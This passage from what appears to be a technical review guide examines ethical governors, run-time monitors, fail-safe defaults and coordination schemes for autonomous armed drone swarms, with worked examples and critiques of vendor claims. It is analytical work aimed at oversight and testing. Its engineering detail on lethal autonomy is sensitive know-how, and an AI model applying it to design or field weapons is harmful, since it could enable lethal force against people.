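The main objection is that the governor can be no more reliable than the perception system that supplies its information. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article, argues that sensors may be able to identify something as human but can't determine much else about it. The law doesn't give programmers a usable definition of a civilian either. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines one as somebody who is not a combatant, which doesn't specify anything a machine could recognise.

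The article's example is the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal and then checks the signal against a database. The database can show whether the radar is friendly, but not whether it stands on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a hospital. Adding a prohibition on attacking hospitals would not help, because the governor would have no onboard data showing that a hospital was there.

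The certainty threshold in step 3 deals with only part of this problem. A threshold of 0.9 blocks an identification the software rates at 0.6, but if the software mistakes a farm truck for a military one and rates that identification at 0.95, the mistake passes. The reviewer needs to know how often identifications above the threshold were wrong in conditions like those of the planned use.

The other objection concerns proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. *Wishful Mnemonics* distinguishes the "easy" problem of limiting the damage by choosing and aiming the weapon well from the "hard" problem of deciding whether to use force at all in a particular situation. It considers the hard problem a qualitative judgement for an accountable commander.

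Arkin's prototype used a table to decide how much collateral damage to allow. Each target had a military necessity from 1 to 5. At level 1 the table allowed no collateral damage, and at level 5 it allowed even "high" damage. Arkin's team said the values were hypothetical, but anyone setting real values would still have to judge in advance, without having seen the situation, how much damage each level of necessity justifies. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, reports that there is still no practical way for software to imitate this judgement. *Wishful Mnemonics* and Sharkey (2012) both call for a ban.

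Arkin replies that the right comparison is with human soldiers, who often break the rules. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. A machine doesn't get angry or frightened, and it can hold fire when in doubt because it doesn't have to protect itself. Arkin doesn't claim to have solved the problems his critics raise, and he lists both perception and translating law into code as "daunting". In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he considers it possible to outperform humans, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

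This is a good answer on revenge and panic, but a weaker one on misidentification, since a machine that feels no anger can still mistake a farm truck for a military one. Comparing the machine with soldiers also requires its error rate in the conditions they face. Arkin's simulations couldn't provide that rate, because the project assumed that accurate identification would become possible.

### Run-time monitors and stopping distance

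When a veto layer blocks the release of a weapon, the drone can fly on as before. Blocking a movement is harder because a drone flying at 20 metres a second keeps moving even if the layer rejects its steering command, so something has to supply a better command.

A run-time monitor is a simple, checkable program that watches a complex controller and switches to a backup before the machine crosses a limit. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex. The complex controller can be any arbiter, including a neural network. The backup does one simple thing, such as braking a drone to a hover, and a switching rule determines when it takes over. An engineer can check the backup program and the rule because both are short, even though nobody can check everything a large network might do. If both are right, and the sensors and brakes work as assumed,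 the drone stays inside the limit whatever the network outputs.

The switching rule has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the valley drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and one second passes between the measurement and the start of braking. The distance it needs is:

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 20 × 1 + 400 ÷ 10 = 20 + 40 = 60 metres

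If the monitor acts only half a second late, 50 metres from the boundary, the drone has 30 metres left to brake. It crosses the boundary at 10 metres a second and stops 10 metres beyond it.

| What changes | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 m |
| Braking falls to 4 m/s², for example with a heavier load | 70 m |
| The position may be wrong by 10 m | 70 m |
| The delay doubles to 2 seconds | 80 m |
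| The speed doubles to 40 m/s | 200 m |
| A fixed-wing drone has to turn away, at 5 m/s² sideways, because it can't hover | 100 m |

Slightly weaker braking, a small position error and a slightly longer delay together raise the distance from 60 to 100 metres. A vendor who measured the delay on a test bench with a light drone may have got all three wrong.

The vendor also has a reason to keep the distance short. In an approved area 300 metres across, a 60-metre margin on each side leaves 180 metres for flying at full speed, and a 100-metre margin leaves 100. A monitor that recalculates the distance from the current speed lets the drone use more of the area. At 10 metres a second the drone needs 20 metres, so it can work closer to the edge if it slows down first.

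The US Air Force faced a similar trade-off with the system it has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The designers made it act as late as was safe, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interfering.

A monitor also needs a limit on something it can measure, such as position, height, speed or time since the last approval. The monitor can keep a drone with a poor target-recognition network inside the approved area, but it can't make the network choose the right vehicle there.

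### Choosing the fail-safe default

The fail-safe default is what the machine does when it loses its communications link, can't determine its position, or has a confidence score that is too low. Each of the five usual defaults is dangerous in some situation, although vendors tend to present one of them as the safe one.

| Default | Where it makes sense | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop (hover, land or halt) | A ground vehicle in an empty field | A drone lands on a busy road, or a vehicle halts with another close behind |
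| Loiter | A short break in the radio link | The battery is low, and the drone comes down on whatever is below |
| Return | The link is gone but the position is good | The position is wrong, or the drone brings a live warhead back to its own troops |
| Disarm | A search flight with an armed drone | The weapon is a ship's gun, and a missile is approaching |
| Continue the last order | An unarmed mapping flight | People have walked up to the target since the operator approved it |

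Two of these dangers have already occurred. In a US Navy trial of drone boats, one boat stalled and another ran into it. In the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, bombs that didn't receive updated target data in time went to a preset location instead. Nobody was hurt on that test range, but a preset location may no longer be empty if nobody has checked it recently. Auterion's chief executive says its drones still hit the target when jamming cuts the video. If that is right, they also continue the last order.

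Using the same default for loss of link, loss of position and loss of confidence is a warning sign. Returning home is sensible when the drone has lost its link but makes little sense when it has lost its position. A default for loss of confidence is even harder to rely on, because it never triggers when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

Designers can also put defaults in sequence. The valley drone might disarm as soon as it loses the link, loiter in case the link comes back, and then fly home. Suppose it has ten minutes of battery left, home is 6 kilometres away and the designer wants two minutes in reserve. At 20 metres a second the flight home takes five minutes, so the drone can loiter for three. A headwind of 5 metres a second lengthens the flight to 6 minutes 40 seconds and cuts the loitering time to 1 minute 20 seconds. If a fixed timer kept the drone loitering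 for three minutes in that wind, it would get home with only 20 seconds of battery left.

The reviewer should cause each loss separately, with an inert payload, at awkward moments such as near the boundary or during the last seconds of an approach. The vendor should also show whether a disarmed drone can arm itself again when the link returns, and whether a person can safely approach it after it lands.

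### Authorisation in hardware

A software veto can fail for the same reasons as the software it restrains, such as a bug, an overloaded processor or a late message. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes moving some of the checks onto a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The chip would control when a group may begin a joint action.

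In this design, ordinary software still interprets the sensors and makes plans. It sends the chip small records called tokens, which can include a topic, the sender, a confidence level, a time stamp and an expiry time. The chip releases the joint action only if enough valid tokens arrive within a set period, and it can also require a person's approval. Below the chip, a third layer of simple electronics near the motors can limit thrust or trigger an emergency override.

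Suppose three drones are tracking a truck, and the chip requires recent sightings from two of them and an approval less than five seconds old. If the approval is six seconds old, the group doesn't act. Approvals expire quickly because a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 75 metres in five seconds, perhaps into a village.

Borghoff and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual. It presents no complete prototype, no results from turning the design into working circuits, and no performance measurements. They have built an open-source software version of the underlying coordination model, and they say it showed that the effort of coordinating grows more slowly than the group. That result is about efficiency and doesn't show whether the chip would block an unauthorised action. Their earlier framework, Guarded Swarms, adds electronics that can veto motor commands. The paper refers to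 a "current realization" of that framework but gives no test results for it.

If it worked, the chip would have a predictable delay, which would make calculations like the 60-metre one more reliable. It would not make the information in the tokens more accurate. If the recognition software gives a farm truck a high confidence level, the chip receives a valid token with a wrong number. Engineers can also reconfigure the chip, so they can still change rules that are "enforced in hardware".

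A veto on one drone also doesn't stop the group. In Guarded Swarms, when the electronics force one drone to abort, the others continue with their tasks. That is reasonable if the drone has a failing motor, but the others should stop too if the reason for the abort applies to all of them. Borghoff and colleagues leave group-wide aborts to future work.

### Questions to ask about a veto layer

The reviewer should first check what the veto layer senses independently of the arbiter. For each limit, the vendor should name the sensor the veto relies on and say whether the arbiter uses it too. If both get their position from one satellite receiver, an error in that receiver affects both, and the drone can leave the approved area while the monitor reports no problem. A component's name doesn't show what it senses. *Wishful Mnemonics* points out that the "guilt" in Arkin's design is a number that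 rises with each violation and disables the weapon at a threshold. People have to report the violations, so the number doesn't rise if nobody reports one.

Evaluators should also establish who can change the layer that blocks actions. Arkin's design stores prohibitions from the laws of war separately from mission-specific rules, and two people must approve any change to the prohibitions. But every rule also has an on/off setting that operators can use to override it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a companion component that manages these overrides. An override that makes the weapon hold fire does little harm in most missions. An override that removes a prohibition needs stricter control, and the log should record who used it and when.

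Matthias (2011) argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* that comparing an ethical governor to Watt's governor is misleading because it overlooks a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. A military that installs an ethical governor also wants to win, and the governor may make winning harder during a battle.

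Even if nobody changes the settings, an operator may order something the layer forbids. In an online survey for Arkin's project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The respondents were mostly young, well-educated men who liked robots, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion. The vendor still has to document whether the operator's order overrides the veto, and the reviewer should test that this is what happens.

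Finally, the reviewer needs to know what happens when two vetoes conflict. This can't happen with vetoes on firing, because the weapon holds fire if either one applies, but vetoes on movement can rule out every option. Suppose the valley drone is hovering near the boundary when a rescue helicopter flies towards it from inside the area. One veto forbids leaving the area and the other forbids staying in the helicopter's path. The designer has to decide beforehand which veto takes priority, and a short, disarmed flight outside the area is probably better than a collision.

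A veto can also block the fail-safe default. Suppose a drone is set to fly home if it loses its link, and somebody adds a no-fly zone between it and home. If the link drops, the drone may turn toward home, stop at the edge of the zone and hover until its battery runs out, even though each component would pass its own test. The reviewer should therefore ask for a table that pairs every veto with every other veto and with every default, and have the vendor fly or simulate the pairs that leave the drone with nowhere to go.

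## Check how a group divides the work

When several drones share a task, each can follow its own rules correctly while the group does the job badly. Suppose nine drones have to search the valley for the truck. If all nine start with the nearest slope, every arbiter has worked correctly and no veto layer is triggered, but most of the valley goes unsearched. The coordination scheme has to prevent this.

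Ekelhof and Persi Paoli split a scheme for dividing work among drones into a control architecture, which determines which drones receive an order and pass it on, and a coordination method, by which the drones then decide who does what. They describe four of each, and in theory designers can combine any architecture with any method.

A vendor who calls a group "decentralised" may be describing only one of these parts. Some engineers use "distributed" to mean decentralised, while others mean only that the group divides the work. A group described as "distributed" may therefore still depend on a single coordinator to assign all the tasks.

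### How an order reaches the drones

In centralised control, the operator sends the order to one drone, which assigns each of the other eight its own area of the valley. The eight don't coordinate with each other directly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where pilots fly the aircraft but all coordination goes through the tower. Losing the controlling drone could cripple the group, so designers can arrange for another to take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number. Only a drone with the software and computing power to lead can do this. If only three of the nine have them, the group has no controller once it loses those three.

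In hierarchical control, the operator sends the order to several squad leaders, and each leader instructs its own squad. This makes the group less vulnerable to a broken radio link than centralised control does.

In ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts one order to the whole group, and each drone works out how to contribute without a leader. The group has no single point of failure and can work with few messages, but the operator may not be able to predict which drone will search which slope.

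In behavioural control, every drone carries the same library of programmed behaviours, and the operator picks one, such as "search". The drones can switch to another, such as "track", when one of them finds the truck. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the library to an army's standing procedures. The group is easier to predict than under ensemble-level control, but it copes badly with situations that nobody wrote a behaviour for.

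The differences grow with the size of the group. Suppose an operator commands 100 drones, and each radio message takes a tenth of a second.

| Architecture | Path of the order | Time until all 100 drones have it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | To one drone, which then messages the other 99 in turn | 10 seconds |
| Hierarchical | To ten leaders in turn, each of which messages nine drones on its own channel | 1.9 seconds |
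| Ensemble-level | One broadcast to all | 0.1 seconds |
| Behavioural | One broadcast to all | 0.1 seconds |

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that hierarchical control works particularly well in small groups, because passing instructions down takes longer as the group grows. The delay also grows in this example, but much more slowly than under centralised control.

The reviewer also needs to know how much the order leaves open. In one of the study's examples, the order is to go to an area, look for "red things" and form a protective boundary around them. Somebody has to program what counts as a red thing and how wide the boundary is. More ambitious projects aim for orders such as "secure perimeter", with the robots working out together what the order involves. When the order is broader, the software makes more of the decisions in the reviewer's table.

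Some limits work without specifying what each drone does. When the US military tested Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones choose their paths in flight, so the planners had to think in terms of a "box" of airspace instead. A reviewer of such a group can check whether the drones stay in the box and how they behave inside it, but can't compare each flight with a plan.

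### The UNIDIR comparison

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank the four architectures on five attributes. The table gives the order that their text describes.

| Attribute | What it means | Relative order |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Continuing the mission when links fail or drones are lost | Ensemble-level and behavioural rank above hierarchical, and centralised ranks lowest |
| Predictability | How well the operator can foresee the way the group will carry out an order | Centralised and behavioural rank above ensemble-level |
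| Influence | The operator's ability to step in and change what the group does | Centralised and hierarchical rank above the other two |
| Speed | How quickly the group acts on a command | Ensemble-level and behavioural rank above the other two |
| Sophistication | How technically advanced the system is | Ensemble-level and behavioural rank above the other two |

No architecture is best on every attribute. Behavioural control comes close to combining predictability with resilience, as long as the mission stays within what its library covers. The most important attribute depends on the mission. A reviewer might accept less predictability in return for resilience in a search over empty hills, but that trade-off would be much worse over a town.

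These rankings are judgements that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli made from interviews and published research, not measurements. They chose the five attributes themselves and call the ranks "relative and not absolute". They assume that everything else stays the same, including the group's size and surroundings. A vendor can cite the study to argue that ensemble-level control tends to be more resilient, but not to show that its own group will finish a search after losing three of its nine drones.

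Two of the attributes need care in a weapons review. Speed covers the time until the group acts on a command, but drones that receive a broadcast instantly may still need many messages to agree on how to divide the work. Influence combines the ability to command the whole group with the ability to redirect one drone, and a group may be better at one than the other. In the example with 100 drones, a recall reaches every drone in a tenth of a second under ensemble-level control, but takes ten seconds under centralised control if the controller has to pass it on one drone at a time. Redirecting one drone may be easier under centralised control, because the controller tracks what each drone is doing. The reviewer should time both a recall of the whole group and the redirection of a single drone.

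### How the drones settle who does what

The nine drones over the valley could divide the search by any of the four coordination methods.

| Method | How the group might divide the valley | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and followers | One drone gives each of the others a strip to search | The rule for replacing the leader |
| Consensus | The drones vote on a division or bid for strips | The bidding rule and a log of the bids |
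| Utility functions | The drones choose the actions that score best on a formula for the whole group | The formula and its weights |
| Emergent coordination | Each drone moves away from its neighbours, so the group spreads out | The rules each drone follows and the range at which it detects others |

All four methods may look the same from the ground, since each ends with nine drones spread over the valley. Removing one drone halfway through the search shows whether the group coordinates, but not which method it uses. The reviewer should repeat the test, removing a different drone each time. If the search stops only when the reviewer removes one particular drone, the group has a leader, even if the brochure describes it differently.

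Real systems often mix methods. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a group that shares data by consensus but follows a leader along its route. The vendor should therefore name the method for each kind of decision.

### An auction, message by message

Auctions are a common form of consensus. A "bid" is a number that a drone's software sends to the other drones, usually an estimate of how well the drone could do a task or how few resources it would use. Suppose two drones have to search areas A and B, and each can take one area. Each drone's bid for an area is the number of minutes it would need to search it.

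| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drone 2 | 2 | 10 |

Each drone keeps a list of the lowest bid it knows of for each area and who made it. The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each drone bids for its cheapest area, which is A for both. Drone 1 enters a bid of 1 in its own list, and drone 2 enters a bid of 2 in its own.
2. They exchange lists. Drone 1 keeps A because its bid is lower. Drone 2 gives up A and copies drone 1's bid into its list.
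3. Drone 2 now has no area. It bids 10 for B, the only one left.
4. They exchange lists again, and drone 1 copies the bid for B. It could search B in 2 minutes, but it already has an area, so it doesn't bid.
5. They exchange lists a third time. The lists match and neither drone changes anything, so the division stands.

The drones' search times add up to 1 + 10 = 11 minutes. If the drones had swapped areas, the total would have been 2 + 2 = 4 minutes. Because both drones search at the same time, they would also have finished after 2 minutes instead of 10.

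Every message arrived and both drones bid correctly, so the loss comes from the auction's rule, which accepts the lowest bid first and never reconsiders it. Engineers call such a rule greedy. The loss has no upper limit. If drone 2 needed 100 minutes for area B, the auction's division would take 101 minutes in total, while the best division would still take 4.

In this example, the drones could fix the problem if each sent its costs for both areas. Either one could then compare the two possible totals and propose the swap. When each drone gets one task, a computer can quickly find the division with the lowest total cost, even for a large group, but it needs all the costs in one place. For 100 drones and 100 areas, that means 10,000 numbers, many of which change as the drones move. Designers accept greedy auctions because the auctions need much less information.

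The result also depends on what the group tries to minimise. Suppose drone 1 needs 1 minute for A and 5 for B, and drone 2 needs 5 for A and 8 for B. Sending drone 1 to A and drone 2 to B uses 9 minutes of drone time in total, and the search finishes after 8 minutes. Swapping them uses 10 minutes in total but finishes the search after 5. The utility function has to specify which is better, and the right choice depends on whether battery life or time is scarcer. As with the weights in a single drone's arbiter, the reviewer should find out who set the formula and who can change it.

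### What the bundle algorithm guarantees

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction like this one and extends it to vehicles that can each take several tasks. The extended version is called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. The vehicles in the paper bid with scores, where higher is better, instead of costs.

Each vehicle builds an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, by repeatedly adding the task that raises its own score most. The vehicles then exchange their lists of winning bids. If a vehicle finds that another has outbid it on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids assuming it would do the earlier task. It then refills its bundle, and the vehicles repeat the process until none of them changes anything.

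Choi and colleagues prove that the vehicles reach a conflict-free assignment, in which no two vehicles have the same task. If the vehicles have accurate information, the total score is at least half of the best possible. When the network doesn't change, the group needs at most as many rounds as the number of tasks to assign multiplied by the number of hops a message needs to cross the network. Five drones in a row, where a message needs four hops from end to end, would therefore need at most 40 rounds to assign ten tasks. At ten rounds a second, that could take four seconds, during which a truck moving at 15 metres a second would travel 60 metres.

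The proofs assume that taking on other tasks never raises a task's score for a vehicle. Ordinary flying can violate this condition. Suppose two areas lie side by side behind a ridge. Either one alone takes a drone 10 minutes, but once the drone is there, the other takes only 1 minute more. If each area is worth 12 points minus the minutes it takes, the second area's score rises from 2 to 11 when the drone takes on the first. With a scoring rule like this, the drones may keep outbidding one another and never agree on who does what. A vendor who cites the proofs should show that its own scoring rule meets the condition.

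The vehicles must also be able to reach one another, directly or through relays, because lost messages can leave two of them with the same task. The original algorithm works in rounds, which real radios don't keep to well. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, build on a later version for vehicles whose messages arrive at different times. A reviewer should ask which version a vendor uses, because a proof for one may not cover the other.

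"At least half of the best score" is also a weak guarantee because the percentage depends on how many points each area is worth. In the two-drone auction, suppose each area is worth 12 points minus the minutes it takes. The greedy division scores 11 + 2 = 13 and the best one scores 10 + 10 = 20, so the auction reaches 65% of the best score. If each area is worth 100 points instead, the same division scores 189 out of a possible 196, or 96%, but the drones still take 11 minutes in total when the best division takes 4. A vendor who reports "96% of optimal" should therefore also report the result in minutes or kilometres.

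Choi and colleagues report that the algorithm still produces a conflict-free assignment when the vehicles have different information about their surroundings. This is useful because two drones rarely have identical maps. But a conflict-free assignment can still be wrong. If both drones' maps leave out the eastern half of the valley, the drones will divide the western half between them and neither will cover the eastern half.

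### Flocking

Emergent coordination can work without any messages about tasks. Its best-known form is flocking, which the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds simulated in 1987 with three rules. Each simulated bird keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays close to their centre. No bird leads, and none has information about the whole flock.

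A drone's software can add up the three rules' commands, as in Arkin's motor schemas, with the same risk that the commands cancel out. Flocking also adds a delay, because a change of direction has to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Suppose 30 drones fly in single file, and each copies a turn 0.3 seconds after the drone ahead. The last drone starts to turn 8.7 seconds after the first. At 20 metres a second, it flies another 174 metres in that time, perhaps across a boundary that the first drone turned to avoid.

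Flocking works outdoors with real drones. In 2018, Vásárhelyi and colleagues in Budapest reported flying 30 quadcopters as a flock inside a virtual fence and around virtual obstacles. The drones broadcast their positions and speeds to their neighbours and followed rules that the team had tuned in simulation. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University reported flying ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. Those drones detected the bamboo with cameras and sent one another their planned paths, so they didn't rely only on local reactions.

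Neither result shows a group dividing up a search, and drones can flock well while flying over the same slope repeatedly. To make them cover the valley, the designer has to add a rule such as "move away from ground that any drone has searched recently". The drones then need a shared record of that ground, which requires the messages that flocking was supposed to avoid. Predicting what the whole group will do from the rules for one drone is also hard, so a short list of rules is less reassuring than it looks.

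### Group policies learned in simulation

A group can also learn how to coordinate. In this approach, a neural network called a policy chooses a drone's next action based on what the drone senses. Usually every drone carries a copy of the same network. During training, a simulator scores the group, and the training program can use information about all the drones at once. In flight, each copy has only its own drone's readings and whatever the neighbouring drones send.

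When drones share a score, it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Suppose two drones search 90% of the valley while a third hovers. If all three receive the same reward, training also reinforces the hovering. One remedy is to reward each drone for the difference between the group's score and the score the group would have had without that drone. The third drone would then receive nothing, because the other two would have searched 90% of the valley without it.

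In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported training a policy that flies quadcopters past obstacles and one another. It handled 32 drones at an obstacle density of 80% in simulation, but only eight at a density of 20% in the real demonstration. Transferring a learned policy to real aircraft is still an achievement. However, the task was to reach set destinations without collisions, so the drones didn't have to decide who would search where.

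The ground vehicles that Dong and colleagues tested came closer to learned teamwork, since their network could choose to support another vehicle. But the network ran on a central computer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the vehicles would cooperate if each had its own computer and an unreliable radio.

A learned policy also depends on the partners it trained with. Kott and Stump (2019) argue in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* that a machine can't rely on pre-learned assumptions about the other machines it meets, because they come from different manufacturers and may have learned differently. The same mismatch could arise within one group if one drone misses a software update. A reviewer can test for this by running one drone on the previous version and checking whether the others still divide the work sensibly.

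### CODE and Golden Horde

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software for groups of drones that must work with poor communications. The drones recommend actions, and a person can approve them, reject them or tell the group to collect more data. CODE's manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that it wasn't a swarm project, and they compare it to a wolf pack or a basketball team, in which highly capable members share a plan and need few messages to carry it out.

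DARPA reported flight tests in which up to six real drones worked with as many as 24 simulated ones. It said the group could continue its mission when communications with the commander failed. The tests are evidence about how six real drones coordinate, and they suggest that the software can handle 30. The simulated drones didn't have real radios, engines or cameras, so they couldn't fail in all the ways that real ones do.

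A group of drones can also reassign tasks after a person approves its plan, which a single drone can't do. Suppose a person approves a plan that assigns drone 3 to track the truck because that drone has the best camera. Drone 3 then develops a fault, and drone 5 takes over with a worse camera. The group is still carrying out the approved plan, but the approval may have depended on the better camera. The vendor should specify which changes require the person to review the plan again.

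The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme used a narrower design, which resembles behavioural control. Engineers wrote a set of joint behaviours, called plays, before the flight. The bombs could select a play that fitted the situation but couldn't invent one, and preloaded rules of engagement limited which targets they could choose. The Air Force Research Laboratory said the system didn't use machine learning to choose targets. A reviewer can read every play in advance, which is an advantage over a learned policy. The reviewer should still ask what happens when the conditions for two plays are met at once, and how the group ensures that every bomb picks the same one.

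According to the laboratory's releases, an F-16 dropped two of these bombs in the first test in December 2020. The bombs linked up and detected a GPS jammer, but the rules of engagement gave it a lower priority than other targets, so together they selected the two highest-priority targets. Because of a wrong software load, their navigation systems didn't receive that selection, and both bombs flew to the preset fail-safe location.

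The coordination therefore worked, but the bombs didn't follow the resulting plan, and two missed their targets. A reviewer who saw only the message log would have concluded that the system had succeeded. The reviewer needs timestamped records of both the group's decision and the command that reached each machine's steering to find this kind of fault.

The laboratory reported better results in 2021, with four bombs in February and six, the most in these tests, in May. Two F-16s released the six bombs, which received a new target from a ground station in flight and coordinated their arrival times. The Air Force later moved the work towards simulation instead of putting the bomb into service.

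### The collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to fly alongside its fighters. It wants 500 ready for combat by 2032. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that several flew in formation for the first time on 26 October 2026 and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, controlled them. Some coverage implies that the flight took place in November, when Shield AI announced it.

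The public details come from Shield AI, to which *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes its account. UA.News notes that the company didn't specify how many aircraft took part or which models, so "multiple" could mean two. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) uses the phrase "multi-ship", which doesn't specify the number either.

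Flying in formation requires little division of labour, because a follower can hold its place by keeping a fixed distance and angle from a leader. The air combat tactics are more interesting because aircraft working together against an opponent normally have different roles. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* quotes Shield AI calling these tactics "collaborative". That word could describe aircraft that assigned the roles among themselves or aircraft that flew roles an engineer had assigned before take-off.

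Earlier in October, an F-22 pilot directed one of the uncrewed jets, a YFQ-44A, from the air. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot sent broad instructions and the jet's software worked out the manoeuvres. The formation flight, which tested cooperation between aircraft, was a separate test, according to Defense Daily. The published accounts don't describe a pilot giving one order to several aircraft that then divided the work, although the programme's name suggests this.

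Progress is nonetheless fast. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announced the software's first flight on that jet in February, about eight months before the formation flight.

The software and the aircraft are also separate products. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* describes a government-owned software standard that two suppliers, RTX Collins and Shield AI, are using. The same model of aircraft could therefore fly with different coordination schemes. According to UA.News, Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. An approval that specifies only the aircraft would cover coordination software that nobody had reviewed. The approval needs to specify the software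 version, and somebody has to decide which updates require new tests.

### From two aircraft to thirty-two

Vendors often demonstrate coordination with a few machines and advertise it for many. In August 2024, Shield AI announced that Hivemind had flown two Firejets, small uncrewed jets made by Kratos, in coordinated manoeuvres. Shield AI's president said the company used two because of test objectives and budget, but "it could have been 4, 8, 16, 32, and so on".

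The algorithm may accept any number of aircraft, as he says, but two aircraft form only one pair that can collide or disagree. Four form 6 pairs, eight form 28, sixteen form 120 and thirty-two form 496. If each aircraft sends its position to every other one individually, radio traffic grows at the same rate. A test with two aircraft also can't show how a group reorganises after a loss, because only one is left. A group needs at least three members to divide a lost member's work between survivors, and a reviewer should want a test with more than three.

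Later tests leave the question open. Shield AI (2026) reports a December 2025 flight that again used two aircraft, both Navy BQM-177As. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* reports that the company flew one of its V-BAT drones with several Hornet drones from another manufacturer. The V-BAT relayed radio messages while the software managed the formation and adapted to changes in the mission. Working with two types of drone is a step beyond flying two identical jets. But if the V-BAT was the only relay, losing it could have cut the other drones off from one another. The test would have been more informative if the company had switched it off halfway.

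| System | Largest group in the tests described here | Coordination demonstrated | Coordination still to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE | 6 real drones, with up to 24 simulated | Continuing a shared mission without a link to the commander | The same with 30 real drones |
| Golden Horde | 6 bombs | Choosing among preset plays and timing a joint arrival | Situations for which no play exists |
| Firejets with Hivemind | 2 jets | Coordinated manoeuvres | Any larger number |
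| Collaborative combat aircraft with Hivemind | "Multiple" | Formation flight and joint tactics, by the company's account | Who assigned the roles, and whether the aircraft can reassign them |

A vendor can fill the last column for its own system by flying the search exercise with three drones, then six, then twelve. Each time, it can record how long the group took to agree on a division, how many areas had two drones or none, and how the total search time compared with the time under the best division a computer could find afterwards. If the time to agree doubles at each step, 24 drones will probably take at least twice as long to agree as twelve, and the reviewer can check whether the truck would still be in the valley by then.

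## Look for the ways a coordinated group fails

A search exercise in good conditions measures how well a group divides the search when all its radios, cameras and engines work. Outdoors, messages go missing, hills block radio links and parts break. A group can then fail even though most or all of its drones behave as programmed, so testing each drone alone won't reveal the problem.

### One lost message

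In the two-drone auction, drone 2 gives up area A when it receives drone 1's lower bid. If that message never arrives, drone 2's list still shows its own bid as the lowest, so it keeps A. Drone 1 has received drone 2's bid, but its own is lower, so it keeps A too. If the drones treat silence as agreement and set off, both search A and neither searches B.

The outcome depends on which message is lost. If drone 2's message to drone 1 is lost instead, the auction still ends correctly, because drone 1 would have kept A anyway and drone 2 still receives the lower bid. A test that drops one message at random can easily miss the fault, so the vendor should rerun the auction in simulation and drop a different message each time.

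An observer on the ground would see two drones over one slope and none over another, and the drones' logs would contain different lists of winning bids. The consequences can be worse than a wasted search. If task A is "follow the truck" and task B is "watch the road for people", both drones follow the truck, and the operator gets no warning that somebody is walking towards it.

The usual remedy is to keep exchanging lists during the flight. The next message that gets through makes drone 2 give up A and turn to B, but this approach adds radio traffic and wastes some flying. Designers can also make each drone wait for a confirmation before it sets off, but this delays the start, and confirmations can go missing too. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The reviewer should therefore ask what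 each drone does while the lists differ.

### Why large groups rarely have complete information

Eight drones that all exchange messages directly with each other need 28 links, one for each pair. Suppose each link independently delivers its messages in 99% of rounds. All 28 links then deliver in about 75% of rounds (0.99²⁸). In the other 25%, at least one drone is working with old information.

| Drones | Links | Average failed links per round | Rounds in which every link delivers |
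|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 32 | 496 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | Practically none |

For 100 drones to match the 75% of the group of eight, each link would have to deliver about 99.994% of the time.

A large group can still be acceptable despite these figures, because a good coordination scheme doesn't need complete rounds. For example, a message can go around a broken link through a third drone. But a scheme that waits for every drone to report before it acts could work well with eight drones and never start with 100. The vendor should state how much information can be missing before the group stops or divides the work badly.

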